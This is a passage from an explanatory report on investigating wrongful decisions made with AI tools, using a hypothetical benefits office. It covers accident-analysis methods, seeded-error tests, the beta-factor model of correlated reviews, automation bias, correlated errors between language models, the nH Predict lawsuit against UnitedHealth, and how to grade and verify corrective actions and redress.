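Stanton and colleagues compared eight methods, including HFACS, AcciMap, FRAM, CAST and fault trees, by applying each to the Uber crash. Only AcciMap and CAST covered all six system levels, from equipment to government. AcciMap also reflected six of seven principles about how accidents happen, missing only the gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice. FRAM reflected three, the fewest of any method. AcciMap scored best on practical criteria such as ease of use and training time, and Stanton's team recommended it for investigating road crashes.

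This result needs some caution. Two of their four sets of criteria come from Rasmussen's work so, as they acknowledge, it isn't surprising that his method did well on them. They also rated the practical criteria themselves. On the other hand, one of the eight methods was partly Stanton's own, and it was not rated best.

The comparison found little evidence about whether different analysts reach the same results. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports an experiment on this question. Thirty safety practitioners learned AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, then analysed the Uber crash with each. They repeated the analyses four weeks later. The researchers compared each practitioner's two attempts, and also compared the results of ten practitioners with one another.

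The main measure was the "hit rate", the share of one analysis's choices that another analysis matched. A hit rate above 0.80 counted as acceptable.

| Comparison | AcciMap | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| The same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Different analysts (median) | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Neither method came close to the acceptable level, but analysts agreed with each other more when using CAST. AcciMap's main problem was the arrows linking factors. Different analysts typically matched 57% of each other's choices about which level a factor belonged to, but only 27% of the links. An AcciMap of Ms A's case might therefore list the right contributions but be unreliable about what led to what.

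Earlier studies reviewed in the paper had similar findings. In one study of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, the causes analysts identified overlapped by 65% with CAST and 38% with AcciMap. In another, three teams used AcciMap on the same health-care case and drew 15, 21 and 31 links. The teams agreed more about the people doing the work than about the organisation above those people.

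These figures probably overstate the agreement that investigators would reach in practice. The experiment gave participants a finished list of contributory factors and, for CAST, a finished control structure. They only had to sort the factors and, with AcciMap, draw the links. In Ms A's case, investigators would first have to discover that the provider counted confirmed flags as correct, and someone who never interviewed the provider would miss this factor. Participants also had 37 factors to sort with AcciMap but only 17 with CAST, so CAST's advantage may come partly from the smaller task.

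The best response is to have two people draw the control structure or the arrows separately, then compare the drawings and look for evidence where they differ. This takes more work, but if the two disagree about whether the ministry's condition caused the four-minute reviews, investigators know which record to request next.

There is less evidence on how much time and money these analyses take. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of service reliability. According to Google, doing the analysis in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A CAST analysis of a single case may take less time, but it depends on interviews at every level. Stanton and colleagues accept that nobody could fund an AcciMap for each of Britain's roughly 1,700 annual road deaths, and suggest concentrating on crashes with several deaths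 and types of crash that keep recurring.

The benefits office has the same problem, with 660 wrong stops a year. It could sort them all into HFACS categories, then run a full CAST analysis on two or three typical cases. CAST seems better than AcciMap for most AI-assisted decisions, because much depends on whether anyone learns that the output was wrong, and CAST's control structure makes that question hard to skip. AcciMap is better when the main dispute is about laws, budgets or regulators.

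The available data also limit the choice of method. Stanton and colleagues note that most road-crash data concern drivers, equipment and the road, and that much less is recorded about the higher levels. An office that keeps every log but no record of why managers set the time limit has a similar gap. No method can fill that gap, and an investigator without access to managers may have to mark the organisational causes as "potential".

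The table below includes the methods from the previous section. Its ratings of effort are rough judgements.

| When to use it | Method | Evidence it needs most | Effort | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minor fault with a short history | Five whys | Accounts from people close to the fault | Low | Parallel causes |
| An early inquiry with many competing explanations | Fishbone diagram | Suggestions from several departments | Low | How causes combine |
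| Several safeguards that may share a weakness | Fault tree | How each safeguard works and what it depends on | High | Why people designed them that way |
| Many similar cases that need sorting | HFACS | Brief, consistent records of work and supervision | Low per case | Causes outside the organisation |
| Causes spread across companies, regulators and government | AcciMap | Policies, budgets, contracts and operating records | Medium | Gradual drift; its links depend heavily on the analyst |
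| Harm although every step looked normal | FRAM | Observation of everyday work | High | Decisions far from the work itself |
| Parts that worked as designed, or decision-makers who never learned of errors | CAST | Interviews with each controller, and records of instructions and feedback | High | Anyone whom investigators leave out of the control structure |

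## Finding single points of reliance and missing redundancy

A fault tree can show that two checks share a weakness only if the people who drew it knew what the checks depend on. To find these dependencies, investigators can list every check, trace where each one gets its information, and then measure how many errors the checks catch.

### Tracing what each check depends on

The list should include everything the office relies on to prevent or reverse a wrong stop, even if nobody calls it a check. For each item, investigators record where its information comes from, which screen people see it on, how much time they have, and what they gain or lose by objecting.

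| Check | Source | Screen | Time limit | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's threshold | Income record | None | None | The provider counts confirmed flags as correct |
| First caseworker | Income record and score | Review screen | About four minutes | Rejecting a flag means explaining why |
| Second caseworker | Income record and score | Review screen | About four minutes | Rejecting a flag means explaining why |
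| Appeal | The claimant's own papers | Appeal file | None, but payments have already stopped | None known |
| Managers' monthly total | Successful appeals | Monthly report | Arrives after the harm | Managers have to show savings |

Investigators then mark every entry that appears in more than one row. The two caseworkers match in all four columns. The income record appears in the first three rows, so it is a single point of reliance for every step before payments stop. The appeal has its own source, but it helps only people who appeal, and only after they have lost their payments. The monthly total depends on appeals, so managers don't learn of the mistake when an honest claimant gives up.

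Two records that agree are better evidence than one only if the information in each was collected separately, so each source is worth tracing back more than one step. Suppose the office adds a comparison with tax records. If the employer's payroll file feeds both the tax record and the income record, a mistake in that file will appear in both, and the comparison will seem to confirm it.

People can be a shared source too. If the review screen shows that the first caseworker has already confirmed the flag, the second may rely on that judgement. Hiding the first decision until the second caseworker has decided would remove this dependence with very little extra work.

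Investigators should also look for facts that no check used. They can ask what information would have contradicted the output, who had it, and why it never reached a decision-maker. In Ms A's case, these questions lead to the colleague's note.

The map shows where checks could fail together. Two caseworkers with the same screen may still notice different things, so the office also needs to measure how often the checks actually do fail together.

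### Override rates and time per case

The override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject, is easy to calculate from the logs but hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is checking it. An extreme rate is more informative. At ETS, the testing organisation whose software flagged 97% of recordings, reviewers classed every flagged test as either invalid or questionable, so they apparently cleared none. Hoffmann points out that this kind of bias can be hard to see in individual decisions and becomes apparent only across a large set.

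The override rate is more useful when split by score and by reviewer. If the tool's scores are informative, flags just above the 0.80 threshold should be wrong more often than flags at 0.99, and attentive caseworkers should reject more of them. If caseworkers reject both equally rarely, they are probably adding little to the score. The second caseworker's override rate needs its own figure because a combined rate can hide a second review that almost never changes anything.

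Time per case can show that a check could not have happened. Investigators can time someone opening and reading the income record, the notes and the original payslips. If that takes at least six minutes, a four-minute review did not include all of it. A long review is much weaker evidence that the check did happen, since it may include idle time. Investigators can also compare times by outcome. If confirming a flag takes four minutes and rejecting one takes twelve, a caseworker with a daily target has a strong reason to confirm.

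### Seeded-error tests

Neither measure shows how many wrong flags the caseworkers miss, because in ordinary work nobody knows at the time which flags are wrong. In a seeded-error test, the office slips outputs it knows are wrong into the queue and counts how many the caseworkers miss.

The benefits office could start with closed claims from people whose documents prove they were honest. Staff who don't review claims would change the names, enter a yearly bonus as monthly pay, and let the tool flag the result. Both caseworkers would then review each altered claim without seeing the other's decision, and the system would block any resulting stop to benefits. The office needs to count how many errors the first caseworker misses, how many the second misses, and how many both miss.

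The office should seed some claims where the screen hides the contrary evidence, as Ms A's did, and others where it displays the evidence prominently, and report the results separately. If the evidence were always hidden, even a perfect reviewer would miss every error and the test would measure only the screen, while always displaying it prominently would make the reviews look better than they are. The office should also add claims from people who did commit fraud, because otherwise a caseworker who rejected every flag would get a perfect score.

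Staff should know that the office runs such tests, but not when. The office should not discipline staff over the results, because caseworkers who fear for their jobs will focus on recognising test claims. Knowing about the tests may still make people more careful than usual, so the true miss rate could be higher than the measured one.

Suppose the office plants 100 wrong flags. Two caseworkers each miss 20, and both miss 11 of the same flags. If their reviews were independent, they would both miss only about 4 of the 100 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

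### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to work out how much protection a second check adds when it shares some of the first one's failures. Let p be the fraction of errors that each check misses, and let β be the fraction of those misses that have a shared cause.

A shared cause defeats both checks at once, which happens with probability βp. Each check also misses a share (1 − β)p of errors for reasons of its own. Both do this on the same error only by coincidence, with probability ((1 − β)p)². Adding the two gives:

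P(both miss) = ((1 − β)p)² + βp

In the benefits office p is 0.2, so each caseworker would miss 100 of the 500 wrong flags a month.

| How the misses relate | β | Calculation | Wrong flags that pass both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 20 |
| Half shared | 0.5 | 0.1² + 0.1 = 0.11 | 55 |
| Fully shared | 1 | 0² + 0.2 = 0.20 | 100 |

The office wrongly stops 55 claims a month. If all of them began with a flag, β is 0.5. On that estimate, 50 of the 55 get through because of something the reviews share, such as the screen, and only 5 by coincidence. (The formula is slightly rough, because it spreads the separate misses over all 500 flags, although the shared causes already account for 50. Correcting for this gives 55.6.)

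Adding a third caseworker at the same screen would reduce wrong stops only from 55 to about 51, because the shared causes would affect that person too. The probability that all three miss an error would be 0.1³ + 0.1, or 0.101. Adding more caseworkers could not bring the number of wrong stops below 50.

A phone call to the claimant works much better, even if it also misses 20% of errors. If its misses are independent of the caseworkers', it lets through 11 of the 55 errors. The office would need to call only people whose claims both caseworkers had confirmed.

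That result depends on the call being independent. If the phone number comes from the same outdated file as a wrong address, the office may fail to reach exactly the people whose records are wrong. A caller who has already seen a score of 0.91 may also treat an honest explanation as an excuse. It would be safer for the caller to look at the score only after asking how often the claimant receives each payment, and to request a payslip.

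The monthly total of 55 is not enough to calculate β without a separate estimate of p. In an office where each caseworker missed 33% of wrong flags and the reviews were independent, about 54 would get through. In an office where each missed only 11%, but always the same ones, 55 would get through. The two offices need different remedies, since a third caseworker would cut wrong stops to about 18 in the first and make no difference in the second. Seeded errors can be used to distinguish the two cases because they measure each caseworker's misses as well as the joint ones.

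A test with 100 seeded errors is enough to cast doubt on independence, but it estimates β imprecisely. With 11 joint misses and p fixed at 0.2, the 95% range for β is about 0.2 to 0.9. With 1,000 seeded errors and the same proportions, the range narrows to about 0.4 to 0.6. The office could spread the 1,000 errors over a year, but it should start a new estimate whenever it changes the screen or the time limit, because β depends on the reviewers' working conditions as much as on the reviewers themselves.

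### Experiments on automation bias

Sometimes both caseworkers miss the same problem because neither could see the contrary evidence. In other cases, the evidence was on the screen and both accepted the score anyway, which is automation bias. The remedies differ, so investigators need to know how strong the bias is and what increases it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion labelled as coming from an AI when the correction took extra work. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. The benefits office makes rejecting a flag more work than accepting it, because only rejections require an explanation.

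Measuring automation bias properly requires knowing what a person would have decided without the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, discusses a measure that counts the cases where someone makes a correct judgement and then abandons it after seeing wrong advice. This separates automation bias from ordinary mistakes. To apply the measure in the benefits office, a caseworker would record a decision on a claim before seeing the score, then see the score and decide again.

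*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after design to compare the US Military Academy with the general public. Each participant classified aircraft as friendly or enemy in ten scenarios, five easier and five harder. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", with high or low confidence, and the experimenters randomized whether it was correct. The comparison with a human adviser is useful because people may follow any confident recommendation, whether it comes from an AI or a person. Ms A's second caseworker had a score and, if the screen showed it, a colleague's confirmation. An investigator who removed only the score might find that the second review stayed just as weak.

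*Stuck on Suggestions* describes the earlier evidence on time pressure as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task. It also notes that researchers have mainly linked automation bias to multitasking, but have found it in people doing a single task as well, perhaps because the output was hard to verify. Investigators therefore shouldn't assume that the four-minute limit caused the confirmations. They could give some caseworkers eight minutes for the same seeded claims and compare the results.

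How far laboratory results apply to professionals is also uncertain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them problems in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence, and these included all four that found no bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the recommendations properly.

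This should make investigators cautious about assuming that automation bias explains a professional's mistake. But the benefits caseworkers may resemble the online participants more than their expertise suggests. They know the work, yet the office counts the claims they close and they never learn what happens to the claimants. If incentives explain much of the difference between the two groups of studies, professionals with the wrong incentives could show the stronger bias.

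According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, older research on non-AI systems in aviation and monitoring tasks found that users made two kinds of error. They missed problems that the system failed to flag, and they followed its advice when it was wrong. The second kind harmed Ms A. The first matters for software that clears people, such as a tool that rates a patient as low risk. A seeded-error test for such software should therefore include dangerous cases that it wrongly cleared.

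Training and explanations, the usual remedies, are both unreliable. Hoffmann reports that explaining an AI's output has made cognitive biases worse in some cases. She also cites evidence that people who know little about AI rely on it more, while those who know a lot may distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate. The office should therefore test any new training with both seeded errors and real fraud cases, to see whether caseworkers have become better at telling them apart or just more suspicious of the tool.

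### Using a second AI model as the check

A second AI model doesn't always provide redundancy, though it may be cheap, doesn't get tired and has no daily target. It would not have helped in Ms A's case, because the independently built model in the replay also flagged her. Models can also make the same mistakes when the input is correct, and several studies have measured how often this happens.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. It found substantial agreement between models even on questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement can be explained by one model deriving from another. But two models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong in one dataset. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated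 errors. An office that replaces a weak second model with a better one may therefore reduce p while increasing β, and would need to measure joint misses to know whether the change helped.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. It tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and measured how closely their errors matched, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

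This comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models' reasoning is. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so their errors are correlated even without a shared flaw. The human figures have the same problem, but they come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. Still, it seems reasonable to conclude, as the paper does, that asking all three models questions of this kind is only slightly more informative than asking one.

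Having many models vote doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Giving weaker models an equal vote may explain part of the gap, but a majority that makes the same mistake will also outvote the one model that has the right answer.

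The same study found that on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was correct. It concludes that better models or better sources would improve reliability, but consensus would not. Another possible use of several models is to send a case to a person when the models disagree. With 15 models this could produce too many alarms, but with two or three the number might be manageable. This check would miss cases where all the models agree on the wrong answer.

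For the benefits office, the most useful second model would probably read different material from the first. Even a simple program could catch Ms A's error by comparing the income record with the text of payslips, which a far more capable model could not do if it read only the income record. The office can estimate β for a pair of models just as it does for caseworkers, by giving both the same seeded errors and counting how many both miss.

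### nH Predict

A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth Group shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether human reviews are independent of a tool's prediction. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health programme mainly for older Americans. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, uses data on similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility.

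Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT described one such estimate in articles reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Frances Walter, 85, had a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. Medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. It took more than a year for a federal judge to decide that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

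Walter's case shows how a doctor reviewing a decision can use the same estimate the review is supposed to check. It is not evidence of what UnitedHealth did later, because her insurer was Security Health Plan, a naviHealth customer, and her stay was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. She is also not a plaintiff in the lawsuit.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two human reviews. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, reviews the case first and can approve further care. Coordinators who cannot determine that care is medically necessary refer the case to a medical director, a physician. Only medical directors can deny coverage. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for patients already in care and about 122 medical directors.

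In principle, this protects well against wrong denials, because one person can approve care but refusing it requires two. UnitedHealth says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually and do not rely on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators use the tool to help set review dates, although they make the final choice using clinical judgement. So even by UnitedHealth's account, the prediction can influence when somebody asks whether care should end.

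Ross and Herman obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours, though a target measured across a whole caseload would let individual stays vary more. The former case managers also said that they assembled the medical records for the physicians and decided whether to press for more care or recommend a denial.

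If this is accurate, the estimate influences both reviews. The coordinator has an incentive to match it, and the physician sees a file the coordinator assembled, at a time the estimate helped to set. A conscientious physician could still reach an independent judgement by reading all the notes. Ross and Herman reported that a supervisor told staff that one physician wasn't necessarily reading everything. A senior naviHealth manager said the company was unaware of such complaints and trained reviewers to read all the documents.

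The plaintiffs make much the same allegation about targets and discipline in *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), citing STAT's reporting. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation and any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September 2026.

The complaint also refers to a 90% error rate and alleges that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. The reversal rate is not a reliable measure of the tool's errors. The complaint estimates that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, based on a study of a different kind of insurance, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and suggests that the figure covers the whole market, including other insurers.

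A before-and-after comparison is more relevant, but it doesn't isolate the tool's effect either. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Since naviHealth's reviewers, procedures and software arrived together, any of them could have contributed to the increase.

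The order gives the plaintiffs much of the information needed for a dependency map. UnitedHealth must produce documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. It must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict, and documents on whether the tool's designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The court did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the source code, data or rules, so the plaintiffs may be unable to reproduce a prediction.

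They might still be able to test the human reviews by giving a random sample of old files to physicians who see neither the estimate nor the original decision. If these physicians approved more care in many of the cases that naviHealth had denied, especially where the estimate was too short, it would be hard to argue that the original reviews were independent. Checking whether stays tend to end on the predicted day would be a weaker test, because coordinators may schedule reviews around that day, which would make stays cluster there even if every physician ignored the estimate.

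The court has not decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the original claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The main remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As of September, when UnitedHealth filed its answer, the court had not allowed the case to proceed as a class action.

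At a hearing on 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October 2026 and asked both sides to propose new dates for later stages. Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) had set the earlier timetable in May, in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. It gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

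## Turning findings into corrective action

Ms A's investigators have identified several factors that contributed to the harm. Managers need to know how each one contributed before they can choose what to change, and anyone who doubts the explanation needs to be able to check it.

### Writing a finding that others can check

Hospitals have a widely used format for this. IHI's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, American guidance from 2015, asks investigators to write that a cause led to an effect, which made a harmful event more likely. Its five rules are:

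- Show the link between cause and effect.
- Describe what happened specifically, without words such as "poor" or "careless".
- Give an earlier cause for every human error.
- Give an earlier cause for every breach of procedure.
- Treat a failure to act as a cause only if someone already had a duty to act.

"The caseworkers carelessly missed the note" breaks most of these rules. The last rule matters because managers had never told caseworkers to look in the other system. The rule still allows criticism of an office that never assigned anyone the duty. In IHI's example, a nurse did not check for urgent orders, and the rewritten finding gives the cause as the hospital's failure to assign anyone to check them.

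The guidance also requires evidence for each factor, but its template has no line for the investigators' confidence. Adding one would be worthwhile, because the evidence can be stronger for some parts of a finding than for others.

| Part of the finding | Entry for the hidden note |
|---|---|
| Factor | The review screen did not show notes from the office's other system |
| Mechanism | Both caseworkers saw only the record that had triggered the flag, which made them more likely to confirm it |
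| Evidence | Investigators opened the screen with a caseworker's permissions; the note was 22 days old when the caseworkers confirmed the flag |
| Confidence | High that the screen hid the note; moderate that seeing it would have changed the decision |
| What would change this view | In a test, caseworkers who can see the note confirm the flag just as often |

The last row lists the test a sceptic could run. Managers can also use the two levels of confidence to choose a remedy. Showing the note takes little effort, so the office can do it immediately, but its effect is too uncertain for the office to rely on this remedy alone.

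### The action hierarchy

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) grades corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed this action hierarchy in 2001, modelling it on one that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

Weaker actions include training, warnings, new policies and double checks. Intermediate ones include software changes, checklists and lighter workloads. Stronger actions include simplifying a process and adding "forcing functions", which make the error impossible, such as tubing that fits only the right device.

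In the hierarchy, having one nurse review another's dose calculation is a double check, which is weak, while having two nurses calculate the dose independently is redundancy, which is intermediate. Ms A's second caseworker was a double check that managers had mistaken for redundancy.

Six possible measures for the benefits office could be graded like this:

| Measure | Strength | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
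| Train caseworkers to recognise one-off payments | Weaker | Fades as people forget or leave |
| Add a third caseworker at the same screen | Weaker | Cuts wrong stops from 55 a month to about 51 |
| Show the notes beside the score | Intermediate | Helps only if caseworkers read them |
| Have someone who hasn't seen the score phone the claimant | Intermediate | Cuts wrong stops to about 11, if the call is truly independent |
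| Make the income form reject any payment without a stated frequency | Stronger | Prevents most errors like the one in Ms A's record |
| Program the payment system so that it can't stop a payment until any appeal is over | Stronger | Leaves the wrong finding in place but prevents the loss of income |

A measure's grade depends on how the office carries it out. A memo telling staff to wait for the appeal would be a new policy, which is weak because a busy caseworker could forget it, but the same rule built into the payment system is strong. IHI wants at least one stronger or intermediate action from every review, and accepts weaker ones as a stopgap or to support better ones.

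A measure with a high grade won't necessarily help the most people. The new income form would stop one kind of error at its source, while the phone call could catch many kinds of wrong record. The grades can also be odd. "Tangible involvement by leadership" counts as stronger, although it depends on managers staying interested.

There is little direct evidence that the hierarchy predicts which actions work in hospitals, as Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*. Suicide prevention on psychiatric wards gives some reason for caution. According to *Umbrella review of psychosocial and ward-based interventions*, prevention has concentrated on changes to the environment, such as removing fixtures that patients could use to hang themselves. Suicide rates among UK in-patients have not fallen since 2016, though the changes may have kept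 them from rising. The hierarchy is still a sensible default, but the office needs to test the actions it chooses.

### What hospital investigations recommend, and whether harm recurs

Lea and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and extracted 4,579 recommendations from hospital investigations. Of the 3,262 that fitted the hierarchy, just under 7% were strong and 65% were weak. Training alone made up 39%. Another 656, such as "Medication incident action plan implemented", were too vague to classify.

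More recent investigations look only slightly better. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents at 56 Australian health services. They rated 6% of the recommendations as strong, 51% as medium and 43% as weak. But they counted reviews of existing policies as medium, and counting those as weak would raise the weak share to about 62%.

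In the Australian reports, the weakness starts earlier, in the analysis. Nearly half of the contributing factors related to the people involved, such as staff decisions or team communication, although almost every report was presented as taking a systems approach. About 23% of the reports listed no contributing factors, and 14% contained no recommendations.

Finding out whether the same harm happened again is harder. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017) studied one large American medical centre and found that several types of event recurred despite repeated analyses. According to ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, the sample was 302 analyses from 2001 to 2008, of which 106 produced 731 proposed solutions. Training was the most common solution, at 20%. Surgical teams still left objects inside patients after repeated investigations of such cases.

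The evidence that the investigations work is weak, although recurrence alone doesn't prove they were useless, because there might have been more events without them. None of the studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed gave full figures on recurrence. In one study, local managers rated 84% of 277 completed actions as having made things "better" or "much better" and none as having made things worse, but people judging changes in their own hospital have a reason to be generous. Bowditch and colleagues also found little evidence that investigating incidents reduces harm to patients.

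The benefits office should therefore not assume that a thorough investigation will protect the next claimant. The studies don't show whether the record is poor because investigators recommend weak measures or because hospitals fail to carry out good ones.

### Why England replaced its framework

England's National Health Service (NHS) has changed its approach to investigating incidents. Its Serious Incident Framework relied heavily on root-cause analysis. *Closing investigations* dates the framework to 2010, with an update in 2015. Every incident classed as serious needed an investigation, and hospitals had 60 working days to produce a comprehensive report on complex cases.

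*The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* reports that critics complained about the quality of serious incident investigations and how little anyone learned from them. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* describes fragmented reporting and oversight systems, and limited progress in reducing harm after two decades of attention. Root-cause analysis also suited some incidents badly. In mental health care, for example, the causes of a death are often uncertain, so a single chain of causes may be little more than a guess.

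NHS England introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in August 2022 and made it mandatory for NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, from autumn 2023 (Couto and Welch, 2026, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*). Trusts no longer have to investigate every serious incident in depth. They choose cases according to national requirements and local priorities, which is meant to leave more time for improvements. Investigators look at how people, tasks, tools, surroundings, the organisation and outside pressures interact.

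In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it at one large mental health trust. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score rose from 0.86 to 2 for involving the people affected and from 1.14 to 2 for using a systems approach. The scoring tool was designed for the new kind of report, which put the old ones at a disadvantage.

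The recommendations changed much less. The weakest category, which covers training, policies and other attempts to influence staff behaviour, made up 82% of recommendations before the change and 89% after it. With so few reports, chance could easily explain that difference. The newer reports contained 136 recommendations, compared with 57 in the older ones, so the number of stronger recommendations rose from 10 to 15. But all seven of the newer cases were homicides or non-accidental deaths, while the older ones were more varied.

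This small study, by people who mostly work in the NHS, examined reports rather than later harm. It gives no reason to think patients are less safe under the new framework, but it suggests that better analysis doesn't automatically lead to stronger remedies. Challinor and colleagues also cite interviews in which staff thought the new approach improved learning but doubted whether it would improve care.

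### Checking that a fix works

Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* distinguishes process measures, which show whether an organisation has made a change, from outcome measures, which show whether the change worked. The benefits office needs both. It could open 50 claims with a caseworker's permissions and confirm that the notes appear on all of them, but this would not show whether anyone reads the notes.

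IHI recommends deciding in advance how and when to check a corrective action, and what result counts as a pass. In its example, a patient takes an oxygen cylinder into a scanner room and the magnet pulls the cylinder in. The hospital decides to install metal detectors. Ten days after the installation deadline, a named safety officer will carry five metal objects past each detector, and every object must set off the alarm.

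The benefits office can best measure the outcome by repeating the seeded-error test. In the original test, both caseworkers missed the same 11 of the 100 wrong flags planted. Suppose managers expect the new screen to halve that rate to 5.5%. They could plant 1,000 equally difficult wrong flags over the following year and announce beforehand that more than 70 joint misses will count as failure.

A screen that really halved the misses would fail this test only about one time in 50, and a screen that changed nothing would almost certainly fail. With 100 planted errors and a limit of six joint misses, the screen that halved the misses would fail about three times in ten. Setting the limit in advance also prevents managers from seeing 90 joint misses and deciding that any improvement is good enough.

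The original 11% is uncertain, since a sample of 100 is consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 19%. To avoid relying on it, the office could give the new screen to a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers for a few months and compare the two groups. This would also help separate the effect of the screen from that of a quieter month or a new training course.

Each remedy can also move harm elsewhere, and the office should decide in advance how it would notice.

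| Remedy | Where harm could move | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Notes beside the score | Longer reviews delay other people's claims | Waiting times for new claims |
| Phone call to the claimant | People who can't answer the phone lose payments | Wrong stops among claimants the office couldn't reach |
| Stricter income form | Claimants who can't complete it give up | Unfinished applications |
| No stop before an appeal ends | Claimants who lose the appeal owe more money | Size of repayment debts |
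| Any measure that makes rejecting flags easier | Caseworkers clear real fraud | Planted fraud cases that caseworkers miss |

The office should also count every stopped payment, whatever the official reason. If stops for suspected fraud fall but stops for "missing documents" rise by the same amount, honest claimants may be no better off.

### What the office owes the people it harmed

Correcting the screen protects future claimants but does nothing for Ms A. IHI separates telling patients about the harm from the investigation, though it wants patients to hear the findings and comment on the proposed actions. This separation also makes sense in the benefits office, because investigators can give a redress team the list of affected claims without sharing what caseworkers told them in confidence.

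To find the other people affected, the redress team should search for every record in which the income form turned a one-off payment into monthly pay. The form may have been making this error long before the office bought the tool, and other decisions, such as help with rent, may have used the same record, so a search limited to flagged claims would miss some people. A search limited to successful appeals would be even worse, because it would leave out everyone who gave up.

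Next, the office has to tell these people. Letters to their last known addresses may not reach those who, like Ms A, have lost their homes, so it should also try phone numbers, email and advice charities. The office should tell each person which entry was wrong, which decision it affected and what it will do next. Formal rules don't guarantee that this happens. England's old framework required trusts to inform families promptly and share the findings, but *Powerless or Powerful?* describes a gap between that policy and what organisations did.

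The office should reopen the decisions without requiring people to apply. If the fault probably affected the result, the office could restart payments before asking for any missing documents. In Michigan's MiDAS cases, a remedy that depended on going to court would have left most of those affected with nothing. The state's review, which didn't require people to appeal, overturned roughly 44,000 fraud findings, while the later class settlement covered only about 3,000 people.

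The office should repay all 55 people whose payments it wrongly stopped each month, whether the tool or a caseworker caused the stop, because all 55 were entitled to the money. The cause of a particular stop might matter if the office wanted to recover some of the cost from the tool's provider.

Paying Ms A the arrears doesn't get her flat back. Fair compensation would also cover costs that followed from the stop, such as moving, temporary housing and interest on debts. These are harder to prove, and claimants whose lives were most disrupted may have the fewest receipts. The office could offer a fixed sum for common losses and let people claim more if they have evidence. If it refuses, Ms A may need a court to order payment.

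### Tracking recommendations and dealing with refusals

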